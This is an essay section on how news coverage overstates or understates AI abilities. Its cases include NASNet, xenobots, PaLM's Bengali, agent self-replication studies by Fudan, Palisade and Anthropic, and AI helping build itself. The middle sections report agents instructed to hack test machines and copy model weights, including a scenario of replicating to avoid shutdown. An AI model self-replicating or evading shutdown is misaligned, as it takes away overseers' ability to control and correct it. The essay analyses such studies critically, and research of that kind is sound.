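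### How close do these tests come to strict zero-shot ability?

Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle comes with worked examples, so a high score shows that a model can infer a new rule from a few cases. This is a useful ability, but it is few-shot rather than zero-shot learning. The puzzle format has also been public for years, so a high score can't show that a model succeeds at a kind of task absent from its training data.

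The Erdős problems are closer to new tasks in one respect, because no solution existed for a model to learn from. But proving theorems is a very familiar kind of task, and the agent can use a large library of proofs. Astra's two solutions are therefore strong evidence that it did not recall the answers, but they show almost nothing about how it would do on unfamiliar kinds of task.

ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no examples or instructions, so the player learns by trial. After 40 moves, it has seen the results of 40 actions, which serve as its examples. The classifier in the zebra example, by contrast, had to name an animal at first sight. Learning by trial may matter more for the larger claims about AI systems, because an agent that meets an unforeseen obstacle can usually try something and see what happens.

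The first results on ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, are probably the closest to zero-shot in the strict sense, because developers had had little chance to practise. The best score was 0.50%, though a harness with better memory might have raised it.

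## How far do popular accounts go beyond the evidence?

Popular accounts of these abilities usually describe real experiments and often get the numbers right. The exaggeration tends to come from one or two words, such as "child", "learned" or "will", which in many cases the researchers or their employers used first.

### Google's "child"

In December 2017, news sites reported that a Google AI had built a better AI than people could. Slashdot repeated ScienceAlert's headline, *Google's AI Built an AI that Outperforms Any Made By Humans*. The Independent wrote that Google's system had "created its own 'child'" and trained it to outperform every comparable human-built system.

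The "child" in popular accounts was NASNet, an image classifier that researchers assembled from two kinds of cell designed by a controller network. Google's papers use "child network" for any network the controller proposes, much as programmers call a process started by another one a child process. These networks got none of their weights from the controller and could not design anything.

Google announced its AutoML project to the public in May 2017 in *Using Machine Learning to Explore Neural Network Architecture* (Le and Zoph, 2017). According to Futurism's *Google's AutoML* (2017), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, recalled his team joking that they had achieved "AI inception". Later that year, Tech Monitor's *Google AI creates novel neural network NASNet* compared NASNet to the reproducing androids of *Blade Runner*.

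The headline claim about NASNet, "outperforms any made by humans", was wrong because it left out the word "published". In the post that announced the result, *AutoML for large scale image classification and object detection*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) put NASNet 1.2% ahead of all published results and level with the best unpublished one.

ScienceAlert made other mistakes in its story. It reported that NASNet recognised objects in real-time video, but the tests used photographs. It described a 4% improvement at locating objects as "4 percent more efficient". It also reported that AutoML improved NASNet thousands of times, but each round trained new networks from scratch, and the feedback went to the controller.

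ScienceAlert had republished the text from Futurism, and the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI created a ‘child’ AI to help it solve problems* (2017) shares whole sentences with it. The claim appears in several outlets but may therefore come from one writer's reading of one blog post.

### Robots made of frog cells

In November 2021, CNN ran the headline "World's first living robots can now reproduce, scientists say". The robots, called xenobots, were clusters of a few thousand frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues put these clusters in a dish with loose frog cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles, and the larger piles developed into new swimming clusters over several days.

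AI was used only to choose the clusters' shape. Round clusters soon stopped producing new ones, so the researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to search simulated body shapes for one that would keep going longer. It found a C shape, and clusters that people built in that shape lasted for more generations.

The algorithm copied nothing. The clusters contained no computer or program, and they needed people to supply fresh cells. The result was striking, but it concerned frog cells and has no bearing on whether an AI system can copy itself. Someone who reads that an AI designed robots that reproduce could easily conclude that the AI itself had reproduced. CNN added little exaggeration of its own, because the University of Vermont, which took part in the research, had already titled its press release "Team Builds First Living Robots—That Can Reproduce".

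### The model that "taught itself" Bengali

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* reported that some AI systems were teaching themselves unexpected skills. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that one Google program had adapted on its own to prompts in Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, told him that after very little prompting in Bengali, the program could translate all of Bengali.

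The programme did not name the model, but critics pointed to PaLM, Google's large language model of the time. The paper on it, *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), lists the languages in the training data. Bengali accounts for only 0.026% of the 780 billion tokens, but that is still about 200 million tokens, or some 2,000 books at 100,000 tokens each.

If the model was PaLM, the claim that it was "not trained to know" Bengali was therefore false. Manyika's claim was about prompting, and it may well be true. A model trained on 2,000 books' worth of Bengali and far more English might need only a few examples to start translating, which is still impressive if nobody set out to teach it translation. The broadcast confused needing few examples in the prompt with needing no training, a confusion that the term "zero-shot" also invites.

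### Dropping the instruction

The Fudan University researchers told their agents, which ran on two ordinary open-weight models, to replicate themselves, and the agents followed that instruction. Neither Charles, in *Scientists Are Sounding An Alarm Because AI Has Learned How To Self-Replicate*, nor eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) mentions the instruction. "Learned" in Charles's title implies that the models had acquired a new ability, and "rogue" in eWeek's implies that they had disobeyed somebody.

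eWeek goes further in describing a scenario about shutdown, in which the systems "replicated themselves to survive". The abstract is more cautious on this point, since it only claims that the systems are "able to use" replication to avoid being shut down. Readers who don't know about the instruction have no way to tell whether the researchers tested a capability or a propensity.

But the alarm started with the researchers. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) titled their paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* and warned in the abstract that AI systems could eventually "form an AI species and collude with each other against human beings". Charles quotes that passage, and his article is mostly a faithful summary of the abstract.

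Some popular accounts omit that the models had "followed orders", though this fact was easy to find. An article on SoylentNews in February 2025 called it "the big caveat".

Coverage of the Palisade Research study in May 2026 was better on this point. Futurism's article opens by saying that models can copy themselves "without any help from human co-conspirators", but later explains that the researchers had instructed them to do it. Both statements are true, since nobody helped during the run, but a reader who stops after the first paragraph could think the models decided to copy themselves. The phrase "no human intervention" in the title of the second Fudan paper can be misread in the same way.

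### Whose weights, and how many steps?

Futurism also writes that the successful models copied "their" weights. This is true of the Qwen models, but GPT-5.4 and the Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) likewise says in its introduction that the AI models copied themselves, then lists GPT and Claude models among those tested.

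Air and colleagues state in their abstract that the closed models were "replicating Qwen weights". But they also chose the title *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, and Euronews got the line that self-replication "is no longer hypothetical" from them. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told the Guardian that the world was "rapidly approaching the point" where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. This forecast goes well beyond the experiment, which used machines with planted weaknesses.

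The error here is treating part of the chain, a break-in and the installation of another model, as the whole.

Some outlets were both accurate and readable. The Decoder explained the difference between the two groups of models and noted that the test measured ability, not propensity. Live Science put a caveat in its headline, which ends with "experts say it's too soon to panic".

### From "may be months away" to "will"

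According to Anthropic's October 2026 study of household devices, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), small models "may be months away from being capable enough to self-replicate" on such devices.

ABC's headline mentions small devices and keeps the uncertainty, but changes "months" to "soon". Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* omits the devices, so the warning seems to cover AI models in general. Mint's *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate* moves the claim into the present. *Anthropic предупреждает* drops the uncertainty, and its headline states that "AI worms" will take over smart TVs and robot vacuum cleaners in 6 to 12 months.

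That last figure comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the article, he said that a swarm of replicators could be ready by then and would be capable of taking over the internet, not that it would do so. The same article says that the experiment took place on 15 TV boxes and, a few sentences later, that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight test nodes. The eight nodes were emulated devices, and the TV boxes ran a different model, which people had installed. A reader of the article would naturally assume that GLM-5.2 had spread from one TV box to the next.

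Small changes of wording in the body of an article can matter as much as the headline. Mint writes that small models can complete "many of the steps" in replication. The Express Tribune published a Reuters report in which they could complete "the many steps needed", which sounds like all of them. The newspaper's subheading is that these models "could replicate, but struggled to complete the entire process", which is contradictory because replicating means completing the entire process.

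Freedom Bunker's headline says a Chinese model "Pulled It Off", but the article explains under "The Fine Print" that the model had installed a smaller one. Cybernews warns in its headline that self-replicating models "could soon usurp your fridge", then tells readers in the article not to expect a machine revolution in the coming months. In both cases, the full article would leave a careful reader reasonably well informed, but the headline alone would not. Bonifacic's (2026) Engadget article, *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, is calmer, and its summary calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

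Anthropic is partly responsible for this. The title of its study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, is in the present tense, so Mint's headline is close to a paraphrase. Daniel Freeman, who co-wrote the study, posted "whatever we do, they're coming!" on X.

### When AI "helps build itself"

Reports on self-improvement seem to go wrong more through their choice of definitions than through invented facts. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) is careful, because an AI system can help build something while people do most of the work. But the article's first sentence describes AI advancing itself "soon" and "without human involvement". eWeek's *Anthropic Warning* covers the same essay and notes that, by Anthropic's own account, current systems are not fully autonomous.

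The essay's title, *When AI builds itself*, is unhelpfully ambiguous. "When" can mean "in cases where" or "at the time that", and the second meaning implies that AI will build itself. In the text, Anthropic says that, by its own strict definition, this hasn't happened yet.

Yet a few months earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had told *TIME* that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was "a present phenomenon". Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes him alongside OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself and Google DeepMind's claim that a model made its own training more efficient. Each of these claims is defensible, but Google itself put the saving in training time at 1%, and "helped build itself" would be true of a model that had fixed a single fault in its training code. People who repeat Hubinger's quotation can also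 easily leave out "in the broadest sense".

### Errors in the other direction

Sceptics have made equally large mistakes. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median answer was 2.3% among superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting events) and 8.6% among AI specialists. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores. The contest's problems are new each year, so the systems couldn't have looked up the answers. An event with a probability of 8.6% happens about one time in twelve, so the specialists' forecast is not absurd in hindsight, but the superforecasters' 2.3% is harder to defend.

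A second low forecast, about self-design, came from Ryan Greenblatt. He estimated that AI would speed up AI research by a factor of at most 1.3 in 2026, but METR's assessment implies a much higher factor, around 1.7, for Anthropic. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Olympiad because it covers a single company and has a wide margin of error. Greenblatt takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, so low forecasts don't come only from people who want to play the technology down.

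Old results also mislead when people keep citing them. "The best AI scores 0.5% on a test that humans can solve" was a fair summary of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, the best score on the same kind of harness was 62.7%, more than a hundred times higher.

Other dismissals rely on true statements that don't settle the question. The Fudan models did what they were told, but a criminal could give the same order. Jamieson O'Reilly told the Guardian that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be as conspicuous as walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain", but the open-weight model that did best in Palisade's study was much smaller than 100 gigabytes.

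Readers sometimes raise the standard that a demonstration must meet. One reader of SoylentNews found self-replication "completely uninteresting" until models could provide their own hardware. This is a reasonable standard for the strong form of the claim, but under it none of the progress between copying a folder and renting a server would count.

### How often does this happen?

The best-known measurements of exaggeration come from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the underlying papers and 668 news stories.

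| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

News stories were far more likely to exaggerate when the university's press release had already done so. The study can't prove that the press releases were the cause, since universities and journalists may both be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. But the results fit what happened with the xenobots and the "red line".

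Most research on AI news has measured things other than its accuracy. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, looked at 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. About a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, roughly twice the share from universities. These figures help explain why companies' wording spreads so widely, but they don't show how often the articles were wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, drew their list from more than 50 articles. One pitfall is describing AI systems as if they acted independently of people, as in "taught itself".

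No study seems to have measured how often news reports overstate or understate self-design, self-replication or zero-shot ability. This section covers cases where the wording and the evidence clearly differ, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are.
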